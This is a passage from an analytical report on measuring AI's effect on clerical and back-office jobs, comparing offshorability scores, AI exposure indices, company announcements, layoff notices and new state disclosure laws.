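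In a 40-hour week, 8.5 per cent is nearly three and a half hours. That alone seems too little to let someone support about 50 per cent more clients, so the accountants who adopted AI probably differed from the others in other ways, perhaps by having busier practices or simpler clients. The 277 accountants were not a typical group either. According to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), nine worked for the partner company and nearly all the rest used its software.

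CFO Dive reported that 62 per cent of the accountants were concerned about errors. Senior accountants tended to step in when the software's confidence dropped. Junior staff more often accepted its answers, including those it had flagged as uncertain, and gained less from it, according to Stanford's business school. This is the reverse of the pattern in customer support, where beginners gained most. The difference may arise because a support agent finds out quickly if a suggested reply has not solved the problem, whereas a wrong ledger entry may go unnoticed for months.

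Choi and Xie say that generative AI can help accountants "without displacing the professionals who perform it", but their data do not really test this. The outcomes they registered in advance include the number of clients, the division of working hours and staff retention, and MIT Sloan's list of questions for future research includes which roles will still exist. The data would also miss any jobs lost at rival firms whose clients moved to accountants who use AI.

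### What companies announce and what they file

Companies often describe AI's effect on their staff in terms that outsiders cannot check. In one of the best-known claims, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna's 2025 prospectus for its American share sale gives firmer figures, showing that its workforce fell 38 per cent, from 5,527 employees at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024.

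The filing records how many employees remained but not which jobs disappeared or why, so it does not confirm the announcement, although the two appear to fit together. Klarna bought most of its customer service from outside contractors, so most of the 700 agents would not have been among the 5,527 employees. The company had also made heavy losses in 2022 and was cutting costs. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, attributed much of the decline in headcount to a hiring freeze, under which people who left were not replaced.

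In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the focus on cost had gone too far and lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again and planned to have them work flexibly and remotely. Depending on their contracts, these agents might not appear in the employee count either, so the original cut and the rehiring might not show in the company's accounts.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime to cope, and took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, accepted that the jobs had not been redundant and let the workers keep them. The bank employs about 50,000 people, so cutting 45 jobs would not have visibly changed its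 annual headcount. The public learned that the claim was wrong because a union challenged it, and Kinder could find no such organisation for American clerical workers.

Some of the most detailed evidence from inside a company comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. By August 2026, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. The company processed more contracts and closed more sales per salesperson. People became the bottleneck, since even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

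Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, and few payroll offices resemble it. The finding on junior staff is still relevant because it concerns jobs that a growing firm never creates. But the number of junior hires can rise even as their share falls if total hiring grows fast enough, so counting the missing jobs would again require a counterfactual.

### Finishing whole pieces of work

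Imas points out that a firm saves a whole salary only when no tasks are left in the job, so it matters whether AI can finish a piece of work by itself. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 240 real projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the original brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

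In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 41.3 per cent for the model released in November 2026 and 17.9 per cent for the previous version.

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testing conditions also became more generous. In 2025 the agents spent an average of $2.34 per project. In the July 2026 test, Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150, had 24 hours, and worked with a second agent that inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Even $150 is less than the median freelancer's fee, so an employer could reasonably pay for the same arrangement.

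These projects are not clerical jobs, and many consist of video, 3D modelling, graphic design or architecture. Mazeika and colleagues excluded customer service, along with work that requires contact with the client or has no defined end. They also left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects, and this exclusion made the score lower than it would have been for remote work in general. The final set includes data entry and transcription but not bookkeeping.

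A payroll clerk handles hundreds of small, similar items in the company's own systems, works to a deadline, and has to answer for mistakes. An AI may process timesheets well even if it cannot animate a pair of earphones, while one that can design an advertisement may lack access to the payroll system or not know which manager always approves overtime late.

Other tests are somewhat closer to office work. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, up from 31.4 per cent for its predecessor, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 per cent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. If AI completes half of an office's workflows, someone still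 has to find and fix the failures. That could take most of the old staff or very few, depending on how easy the failures are to spot.

### From time saved to jobs lost

A typical workplace trial gives some workers a tool, withholds it from others and compares how fast they work. Everyone in both groups has a job throughout, even when the AI competes directly with people. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) tested an AI sales agent on shopping websites, 20 of which had staffed live chat. The researchers randomly assigned visitors to human staff, an AI agent or no agent, and compared purchases and customer satisfaction. The sites had to keep their human staff so that the AI could be compared with them.

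If a call centre with 100 agents runs a trial and finds that a tool lets them handle 15 per cent more calls per hour, it needs only 87 agents for the same calls. The manager might leave the next 13 vacancies unfilled, keep all 100 agents and answer the phone sooner, or bring back calls that a contractor had been taking, in which case the contractor loses the jobs. The trial result is 15 per cent in every case. In the employment formula, a trial helps to estimate the share of labour that AI saves, but it doesn't measure how much more work customers will want or how much of the saving will go into lower prices.

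Workers may spend some of the time AI saves them on other duties or longer breaks, so the employer never gains it. Studies of individual workers can record these changes, but employers decide staffing for the office as a whole, usually months later.

By then, there is often no comparison group left. Alibaba gave its assistant to all agents the day after the first trial ended, and did the same with its AI agent after the second. If its customer service workforce shrank the following year, the cause might be AI, weaker sales, or too much hiring the year before. The Cabot Bank study follows staffing for a decade, but there was no similar bank without imaging to compare it with.

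To measure displacement directly, researchers would have to randomly assign whole offices or firms to go without the tool for a year or more, and count everyone who did the work, including agency staff and suppliers abroad. Even then they would miss jobs lost at competitors whose customers moved to the faster firms. Employers are unlikely to volunteer, since a company that believes a tool saves money has little reason to withhold it from half its offices for that long.

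## Scores of which jobs could be offshored or done by AI

Because nobody runs experiments on whole offices, many economists instead score each occupation by how easily its work could be moved abroad or done by a machine, then count the jobs above a chosen cutoff. The Princeton economist Alan Blinder established this method for offshoring in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), and researchers now score occupations for AI in much the same way. Enough time has passed to compare Blinder's scores with what happened to the jobs.

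### Three questions about each job

Blinder wanted to know which jobs could face competition from workers abroad within a decade or two, and made no estimate of how many would actually go. The test was whether someone could deliver the service electronically over a long distance with little loss of quality. Blinder sorted 817 occupations with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the worker have to be at a particular place in the United States? If so, as with a farmer or a child care worker, the job is "highly non-offshorable".
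2. If not, does the worker have to be physically close to the rest of the work unit? If not, the job is "highly offshorable". A proofreader can work almost anywhere.
3. If the worker does have to be near the unit, must the whole unit be in the United States? If so, the job is "non-offshorable". If the unit could move together, as a factory can, the job is "offshorable".

| Category | Score | Occupations | Jobs in 2004 | Examples |
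|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | 76–100 | 59 | 8.2 million | Data entry keyers (100), billing clerks (90), bookkeeping clerks (84) |
| Offshorable | 51–75 | 151 | 20.7 million | Accountants (72), bill collectors (65) |
| Non-offshorable | 26–50 | 74 | 8.8 million | Stock clerks (34), shipping clerks (29) |
| Highly non-offshorable | 0–25 | 533 | 92.6 million | Child care workers (0), nurses, taxi drivers |

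Blinder and a research assistant chose each occupation's exact score after reading its entry in O*NET, the Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks. For data entry keyers, O*NET rates the importance of "interacting with computers" at 75 out of 100, communicating with people outside the organisation at 8, and caring for others at 4. Nothing in the job ties it to a place or a customer, so it scored 100. The scores rank occupations by how easily they could be offshored, but don't measure how much easier one is to offshore than another.

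Blinder classified large, mixed occupations more roughly. Some customer service representatives work by telephone and others travel to meet customers, so he split them into four equal parts and put one in each category. His total therefore relies on a guess for the occupation with the most jobs in today's back office.

The strictest count includes only the first two categories, which held 28.9 million jobs, or 22.2 per cent of US employment in 2004. A middle count adds third-category jobs that scored 37 or higher and reaches 25.6 per cent. Including the whole third category gives 37.8 million jobs, or 29.0 per cent. Blinder thought the true share was between 26 and 29 per cent.

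### How well different raters agreed

Blinder admitted that the scores were subjective and checked them in two ways. The first was a mechanical index, calculated from five O*NET ratings that suggest personal contact, such as "selling or influencing others". Across 259 occupations, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with Blinder's, where 1 is perfect agreement. The index rated telemarketers among the harder jobs to offshore, because O*NET does not distinguish selling by telephone from selling in person. Blinder reasonably concluded that the formula was at fault, though both rankings could be.

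As a second check, Blinder hired an experienced human resources professional to score the same occupations independently. The two raters agreed on whether an occupation was offshorable at all in 587 of 799 cases, or 73 per cent, compared with about 52 per cent expected by chance. Blinder reports a kappa coefficient of 0.79 for this comparison, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, but the counts in the same paper give 0.44. Among the 202 occupations that both raters rated offshorable, the rank correlation was 0.38. Harvard Business School students agreed more closely with Blinder in *A Replication Study of Alan Blinder's "How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?"* (2008). Their ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with his, although their estimate of the offshorable share ranged from 21 to 42 per cent.

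Jobs with the same title can differ a lot, so Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, surveyed a random sample of workers and rated the job each person held. Their several measures all classed about 25 per cent of jobs as offshorable. The three they preferred agreed with one another 70 to 80 per cent of the time, but measures with that much agreement can still pick out quite different jobs. Suppose two measures each label a quarter of jobs offshorable and agree on 75 per cent of all jobs. The 25 per cent they disagree on is split evenly between them, so both label only 12.5 per cent of jobs offshorable, and half the jobs on one list are missing from the other.

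Blinder and Krueger judged professional coders the most accurate raters of whether a job could be offshored. They pointed out that the Census Bureau could therefore collect this data without adding a question to its monthly household survey, the CPS.

J. Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer tried to avoid relying on personal judgement. Their first method used geography. Customers for most services live all over the country, so workers in an occupation that clusters in a few places probably sell at a distance and could in principle sell from abroad. By this method, 38 per cent of US workers were in tradable occupations. Blinder objected that a version of it rated lawyers and judges 96 per cent tradable and data entry keyers 7 per cent, presumably because keyers work wherever there are offices. Jensen and Kletzer later scored 457 service occupations on O*NET ratings, adding points for work with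 information and computers and subtracting them for caring, creative thinking and contact with the public. Their most offshorable group held 27.4 per cent of service jobs in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Offshoring (or Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Loss Among U.S. Workers*.

*Service-providing occupations, offshoring, and the labor market* (Moncarz, Wolf and Wright, 2008), a Bureau of Labor Statistics study, used ratings from economists who each specialised in particular occupations. They first ruled out occupations with insurmountable barriers to offshoring, which left 160 of 515 service occupations, with about 30 million jobs. The economists then scored each remaining occupation from one to four on four criteria: how easily the work's inputs and outputs can be sent elsewhere, how little it involves other kinds of workers, how little local knowledge it needs, and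 how routine it is. Of the 33 occupations that scored 13 or more out of 16, 15 were clerical.

### What happened to the high-scoring jobs

Those 33 occupations grew by 0.4 per cent a year between 2001 and 2007, while service occupations as a whole grew by 1.3 per cent. If the 33 had kept pace, they would have had roughly half a million more jobs by 2007. Moncarz and colleagues warned against blaming offshoring for the difference. One reason for caution is that their scoring gives extra points to routine work, which ordinary software also takes over. Employment of word processors and typists, who scored the maximum, fell by 7.9 per cent a year, and much of that was surely due to managers typing their own letters.

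The four clerical occupations below appear in both the Bureau's 2008 list and its May 2025 count of jobs. The Bureau revised some definitions between the two, so the long-run changes are approximate.

| Occupation | Offshoring score (4–16) | Yearly job growth, 2001–07 | Jobs in 2007 | Jobs in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 16 | −5.6% | 287,000 | 127,000 | −56% |
| Billing and posting clerks | 16 | +1.2% | 515,000 | 404,000 | −22% |
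| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 15 | +1.1% | 202,000 | 153,000 | −24% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 13 | +1.5% | 1,859,000 | 1,374,000 | −26% |

Three of the four occupations were growing in 2007, but all four have since shrunk by at least a fifth. The scores do not explain much of the difference in their job losses, since bookkeeping clerks scored three points below billing clerks but lost a slightly larger share of their jobs.

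The best-known check on Blinder's scores is *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek 2019), published about a decade after the original paper. It compared the scores of 414 occupations with their job growth in the American Community Survey, a large yearly household survey. High-scoring occupations had grown neither faster nor more slowly than the rest, whether or not Ozimek gave larger occupations more weight. People in high-scoring occupations were more likely to work from home, and the share doing so had risen most in those occupations. Ozimek concluded that employers had used the new technology to hire remote workers within the United States instead of abroad.

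Ozimek was then chief economist at Upwork, which makes money from remote hiring. The main comparison uses public data and a published index, so others could repeat it, and Upwork's interest is more of a concern for the optimistic interpretation. One supporting argument, that American clients on Upwork hire more freelancers from the United States than from any other single country, is weak because most of their freelancers could still be abroad.

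According to a New York Times article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen*, 15 of the 26 "highly offshorable" occupations with data had added jobs and 11 had lost them, for a net loss of under 200,000 jobs. Occupations in the next category had gained more than 1.5 million.

The Bureau's figures conflict less with Ozimek's than they seem to. The 160 offshorable occupations in the Bureau's data also did well as a whole, growing by 1.5 per cent a year. The middle group grew by 2.2 per cent, and only the most vulnerable group lagged. Slow growth in the most vulnerable group and fast growth in the middle one can cancel out when an economist fits one line through every occupation, particularly as Blinder's index also covers factory jobs.

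### Why no correlation does not mean no lost jobs

Suppose two occupations each have 100,000 American jobs. Demand for the first, which is easy to offshore, grows by 20 per cent over a decade, but employers send 15 per cent of the work abroad, leaving 102,000 jobs at home. Demand for the second, which can't move, grows by 2 per cent, so it also ends the decade with 102,000 jobs. An economist comparing the two would find no relation between offshorability and job growth, although 18,000 jobs had gone abroad.

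Something like this may well have happened, because many offshorable jobs were in growing fields such as computing. Among service jobs that usually require a degree, offshorable occupations grew by 3.0 per cent a year from 2001 to 2007 and all occupations by 2.5 per cent. Among service jobs that don't, offshorable occupations grew by 0.5 per cent a year and all occupations by 1.1 per cent. Nearly all back-office jobs are in the second group, so a comparison that pools the two can miss a loss among clerks.

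Errors in the scores also push the measured relation towards zero. If two raters are equally unreliable and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores is roughly the share of the true slope that a regression on one rater's scores will recover. With correlations of 0.38 and 0.60, Ozimek's test may have picked up only about 40 to 60 per cent of any real effect.

The effect of offshoring may also have been small. The most widely quoted forecast, by the consultancy Forrester Research, was that 3.4 million service jobs would move abroad between 2003 and 2015. Spread over the 28.9 million jobs in Blinder's strictest count, that is about 1 per cent a year. By comparison, projected ten-year changes in employment for large occupations ranged from a fall of 36 per cent to a rise of over 50 per cent. Ozimek's result makes it very unlikely that a large part of Blinder's 29 million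 jobs disappeared, but it is much weaker evidence against losses on the scale Forrester forecast.

Offshoring could also have affected pay rather than jobs. The Economic Policy Institute argued that an employer's option to hire abroad holds down wages even if the employer never uses it. Blinder found that the 5.7 million most offshorable jobs paid about 14 per cent less than other jobs held by workers with similar education. But Blinder and Krueger, who rated individual jobs, found that offshorability had no systematic effect on wages or the chance of a layoff.

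An offshorable job could also stay because an employer needs suitable workers abroad. Baldwin and Dingel make this point in *Telemigration and Development*, and add that jobs people can do remotely tend to depend heavily on language and social skills. Blinder's questions covered the work but not the supply of foreign workers, so the scores could be accurate without predicting where the jobs would go.

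### From a task list to an AI score

Baldwin and Dingel describe Blinder's total as the product of two lists, one of scores and one of job counts. Most estimates of AI exposure have the same structure, except that researchers now score each task in an occupation and then average the scores. The usual benchmark is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, which scores a task 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Later researchers mostly use the ratings generated by GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time.

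The table below uses data entry keyers as an example, a job that Blinder scored 100 and the Bureau scored 16. The tasks are shortened from O*NET's list, but the time shares and ratings are invented to show the arithmetic. The last column uses the method for measuring "observed exposure" from *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic.

| Task | Share of time | Could AI do it? | Do people use AI for it? |
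|---|---|---|---|
| Read documents and enter the data | 50% | 1 | 1 (fully automated) |
| Compare entries with the source to find errors | 25% | 1 | 0.5 (AI assists a person) |
| Compile and sort material before entry | 15% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Store finished documents | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| **Score, weighted by time** | | **0.825** | **0.625** |

The first score is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.075. The second is 0.5 + 0.125, because Massenkoff and McCrory give full weight to automated use and half weight to use that assists a person. They count a task only if it occurs at least 100 times in their sample of work-related traffic to Anthropic's Claude models and was feasible according to the 2023 ratings. Claude estimated how workers divide their time. Massenkoff and McCrory's actual figure for data entry keyers is 67 per cent.

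The 67 per cent figure is closest to the share of a keyer's working time spent on tasks that at least some people have begun to automate. A task counts in full once people have used Claude for it often enough, even if few employers do so. The figure doesn't mean that 67 per cent of keyers will lose their jobs, or that AI does 67 per cent of their work today.

### Possible and actual use in office work

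According to the 2023 ratings, AI could speed up 90 per cent of the work in office and administrative occupations and 94 per cent in computing. Actual use falls far short of these figures in every large group of occupations. Even in computing, where people use it most, Claude covers only 33 per cent of tasks. Customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure of any occupation, after computer programmers, and data entry keyers are also in the top ten.

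Massenkoff and McCrory list several reasons for the gap, including legal limits, software requirements and the need for a person to check the result. All of these are common in a payroll office. Some of the gap may also come from the measure, because a firm that processes invoices with another company's model does not appear in Claude's data.

They then used the CPS to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30 per cent of workers whose jobs had no observed exposure. The gap had risen only slightly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the rise was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

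According to the paper, the test could detect an increase in unemployment of about one percentage point among exposed workers. They make up a quarter of American workers, or roughly 40 million people, so one point is about 400,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative support to lose 75,000 jobs a year. At that rate, reaching 400,000 would take more than five years, even if every lost job left somebody unemployed. The result is good evidence against mass unemployment among exposed workers up to early 2026, but it doesn't rule out slow attrition among clerks.

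There was weak evidence of an effect on hiring. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 per cent lower than in 2022, but the drop was barely statistically significant, and there was none among workers over 25. TechInformed reported that Anthropic corrected the chart of these results three days after publication because the labels for the two groups were swapped.

### Forecasts for white-collar work

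*Technology and Labor Markets* (2025) builds a larger forecast on similar scores. Huben Liu wrote it with three of the economists behind the study of LinkedIn profiles and AI use, and it appeared in the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity. The paper compares the text of patents with the content of occupations across almost two centuries. Over the 20th century, new technology shifted demand towards occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. The paper's model predicts that AI will reverse all three trends. Clerks fit the forecast only in part, since most are women but few have degrees or high pay. The forecast also depends on the assumption that employers will respond to AI as they did to earlier inventions that overlapped with people's work to a similar degree.

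The *Iceberg Index* (2025), by Ayush Chopra of MIT and colleagues, measures exposure in wages rather than jobs. They simulated 151 million American workers with 32,000 skills and matched the skills to existing AI tools. AI adoption that is already visible, mostly in technology jobs, covered work worth 2.2 per cent of wages, or about $211 billion. Adding administrative, financial and professional work that AI tools could technically do raised the total to 11.7 per cent, or about $1.2 trillion. The index is named for this less visible work, which includes most of the back office. Chopra and colleagues present it as a measure of technical exposure, not a forecast of job losses or their timing. It is useful as a warning about where to look, but a state government could not use it to estimate how many clerks will need help next year.

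### How much depends on who does the scoring

Blinder's scores varied with the rater. Yin and Ogut (2026) showed in *Who Uses AI?* that AI scores similarly vary with the company whose data the researchers use. Computing occupations account for 3.4 per cent of US jobs but 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of the traffic from businesses that connect to it directly. A score based on these conversations therefore partly measures who Claude's customers are.

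Yin and Ogut built ten versions of the score from Claude and Microsoft Copilot data and used each in the same analysis of employment from 2015 to 2024, covering 13.1 million survey records. Changing only the source of the score made the estimated effect on employment up to 1.9 times as large. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed had employment 0.12 percentage points lower after 2022 using the first release of Claude's consumer data, and 0.22 points lower using the fifth release, 14 months later. When they compared Claude's consumer and business data directly, the estimate was negative for consumer data and positive for business data, but the positive estimate was not statistically significant.

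They also adjusted the scores to weight each occupation by its share of the workforce instead of its share of conversations. This reduced the estimated employment effect by 93 per cent for the measure based on Massenkoff and McCrory's, making it indistinguishable from zero, and by 42 per cent for Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce as a whole. Customer service representatives rose 145 places in the ranking and office clerks 132, putting both at the top with cashiers. The adjustment favours large occupations, and all three are very large, so the new ranking is not clearly a better guide to risk. But it does show that back-office workers can look moderately or extremely exposed depending on the weighting, which most readers of a score never see.

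Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, also examined the choice to give half a point to tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software. The data don't determine that value. With the half point, 36.2 million Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5 on the 2023 ratings. The count falls to 5.5 million if those tasks get no points and rises to 74.1 million if they get a full point. In the data entry keyer example, a full point raises the score only from 0.75 to 0.90, because most of that job is simple reading and typing.

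Mouchel and colleagues also had seven newer models re-rate all 18,796 tasks. The models gave much less credit for software that did not yet exist. The number of workers in jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from 30.1 million to 69.0 million, depending on whether the models could consult recent news and research and whether the researchers adjusted the results to match Claude's actual use. With both the news and research and the adjustment, office and administrative support was among the groups whose scores fell furthest below the 2023 ratings.

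The partial credit for tasks that AI can do only with extra software probably matters more for the back office than for most work, because so much back-office work is done inside the employer's own systems. Once a software supplier connects the AI to those systems, the same tasks can move from partly exposed to fully exposed without any improvement in the AI, so a clerk's score depends partly on what software the employer has bought.

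## Asking employers why jobs went and how they use AI

An exposure score shows which clerks' work AI could do, but usually only the employer knows why a particular post disappeared. From 2004, the US government used its Mass Layoff Statistics programme to ask employers whether they had moved laid-off workers' jobs abroad. Some states now ask whether AI or automation caused a layoff, and the Census Bureau surveys firms about how they use AI.

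### Who reported sending work abroad

The Bureau of Labor Statistics ran the programme with state agencies. When at least 50 people who had worked at one establishment claimed unemployment benefit within five weeks, state officials asked the employer why the layoff had happened and how long it would last. The programme excluded establishments with fewer than 50 workers.

According to GAO, employers reported 1.5 million layoffs in 2003 and attributed 13,000 of them, or 0.9 per cent, to relocation overseas. Most of the 13,000 were in manufacturing, so fewer than 6,500 were in services. Forrester had forecast that 1.7 million service jobs would move abroad in the first seven years after 2003, or about 240,000 a year. The official count for services was less than 3 per cent of that yearly figure. Forrester may have been far too pessimistic, or the official count may have missed most of the moves,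 but these figures are not enough to tell which.

From 2004 the Bureau asked employers whether they had moved laid-off workers' jobs out of the United States, but only about layoffs that lasted at least 31 days. The numbers stayed small. In the third quarter of 2012, employers let go more than 100,000 workers in such layoffs, fewer than 1,600 of them in connection with moving work, whether within the country or abroad. The Congressional Research Service reports that less than 1 per cent of "these workers" had their jobs moved to another country. Read literally, that means fewer than 16 people. If the phrase refers to everyone laid off, it means about 1,000 at most.

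The threshold of 50 captured factory layoffs better than office layoffs. A plant that closes usually dismisses hundreds of people at once, while a company that sends its bookkeeping to India may dismiss a dozen. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the programme undercounted offshoring and detected losses at manufacturers better than at service providers.

The programme also missed attrition almost entirely. People who retire or leave for another job generally can't claim unemployment benefit, so officials didn't notice departments that shrank by leaving vacancies unfilled. If Cabot Bank had moved its exceptions clerks' work abroad as they left, the programme would not have recorded the lost jobs.

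The Bureau ended Mass Layoff Statistics in 2013, after automatic federal spending reductions cut its budget by about 5 per cent and it chose to protect its core surveys. When generative AI reached offices nearly a decade later, the Bureau was no longer asking employers why they had made large layoffs.

### New York's unticked box

The closest replacement comes from the states. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to warn workers and officials before a mass layoff, and several states have stricter versions. New York's version applies to businesses with 50 or more employees. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, explain that it generally requires 90 days' notice. The law covers layoffs of 25 or more full-time workers if they make up at least a third of the site's staff,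 and layoffs of 250 or more regardless of the site's size.

In March 2025 New York's Department of Labor added a box to its layoff notice form for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it must name the technology. By early 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none of the employers had blamed AI or automation, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

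Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) repeated the finding in Newsweek in December, but its count probably dates from the spring, because it describes "the year since New York made the change".

Perhaps AI caused none of these layoffs, but employers could also have left the box blank even if it had. The lawyers Gutstein and Uddin call the box mandatory. The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) notes that the state changed the form without amending the law, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause or can be one of several. An employer that replaced customer service agents with a chatbot while also losing customers could write "economic conditions" on the form without lying.

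Even a properly completed form would leave out losses through attrition, since an office like the wholesaler's never has to file a notice.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that employers hire to help dismissed workers find new jobs, gives a very different picture. Each month it counts the job cuts US employers have announced, sorted by the reasons the employers gave. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025, Giella reports. Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 cuts since the company began tracking it as a separate reason in 2023, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

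The monthly figures swing too much to be a direct measure of displacement. The table combines November totals from Blumenfeld (2026), *Challenger Report*, AI figures from CFi.CN, and May figures from CME Group (2026). The October AI figure follows from CFi.CN's statement that November's was more than 16 times as large.

| Month in 2026 | Announced job cuts | Blamed on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
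| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | about 1,300 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

A handful of large announcements probably determine each month's figure, so the swings don't mean that employers stopped replacing people with AI in October and started again a few weeks later. AI's yearly share of cuts rose from about 5 to 21 per cent partly because other cuts fell, especially in government, where they dropped by 92 per cent. If employers had announced as many cuts overall as in 2025, this year's AI cuts would have made up about 12 per cent of them.

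The report groups cuts by industry, so it can't show how many were clerks' jobs. Technology companies account for the most cuts, 178,450 so far in 2026. The closest sign of a change in the back office is in insurance, which employs many claims and policy clerks. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most Challenger has recorded for them in any month and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. They have announced 13,921 cuts so far this year, more than double the number in the same period of 2025. Andy Challenger, the company's chief revenue officer, said that insurers and consumer goods makers were now among the companies citing AI.

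The Challenger count also includes announced cuts that haven't happened yet, and CME Group warns that it doesn't separate cuts planned soon from those planned for later. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. A company with four years to cut jobs could do much of it by not replacing people who leave. The Challenger count can therefore include attrition that WARN notices miss, but only when the company is large and announces its plan.

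### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

Companies have an incentive to blame job cuts on AI when they speak to investors. Citing AI makes a firm appear to be modernising, whereas citing falling sales or overhiring admits a problem. Critics call this "AI washing". Klarna, for example, promoted its AI assistant while it was cutting costs after heavy losses.

A company may also blame AI for layoffs that it made to free up money for AI. If it dismisses 500 people to pay for computing power, AI is in one sense the reason, but this is not displacement because AI has not taken over their work.

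Employers have reasons to stay silent with other audiences. Many companies have boasted about handing customer service, sales and accounting tasks to AI, but saying that AI replaced people could harm their reputation, according to Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, which reposts a WIRED article. The claim may also start a dispute, as it did at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. A notice filed with a state labour department can create a legal record and brings no benefit with investors, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise leaving the box blank if there were any doubt.

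These incentives may explain why the two American sources disagree. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers nationwide blamed AI for 4.7 per cent of announced cuts. At that rate, New York's WARN notices would have attributed about 1,300 of their 28,300 job losses to AI, but they attributed none. The comparison is rough, because cuts blamed on AI come mainly from a few large technology companies, many of them based elsewhere. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that some employers describe a layoff differently to the state than to the public.

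We can't assume that exaggeration and concealment cancel out, because nobody knows the size of either. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-market analytics company Lightcast have proposed a stricter test, under which an employer's plan should name the work that AI changes. Instead of just citing "AI efficiency", an insurer would have to explain, for instance, that software now reads medical bills that 80 people used to check.

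### Laws that would require an answer

Lawmakers have begun to require disclosure. The table shows where these efforts stood when last reported. It draws on Giella, the National Law Review, and four sources on individual bills: Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*; the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026); a New York State Senate press release, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026); and the text of a New York State Senate bill (2026).

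| Measure | What employers would report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 951 | In layoff notices, whether AI or other automation caused the layoff | Signed 30 September 2026, takes effect July 2027 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In layoff notices, whether the cuts are connected to AI or other new technology | In effect since October 2026 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Every year, how AI affects hiring and business practices | Passed both houses in June 2026, still unsigned in late August |
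| New York S.8928 | In layoff notices, whether AI or automation was a factor | Introduced January 2026 |
| New York automation displacement protection act | Advance notice when AI or automation eliminates jobs or sharply cuts hours | Introduced 2026 |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, to the Department of Labor | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and in the House in June 2026 |

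California's law will produce more usable data than New York's checkbox, because it puts the question in the statute and requires the state's employment department to publish a summary every quarter. But Littler, a law firm, notes that the law leaves the size thresholds for layoff notices unchanged. Like Mass Layoff Statistics, it will cover offices that dismiss many people at once and miss those that shrink one clerk at a time.

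Yearly reports could avoid this problem because employers would have to file them even if they had laid no one off. The AI Labor Information Act would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees. A bill described by the National Law Review in May, apparently an earlier version, set the threshold at 100 employees but included all publicly traded companies. It required employers to report how AI had affected hiring and the size of their workforce, and how many positions they had left unfilled. Of all these measures, the requirement to report unfilled positions comes closest to covering attrition and jobs that a growing firm never creates.

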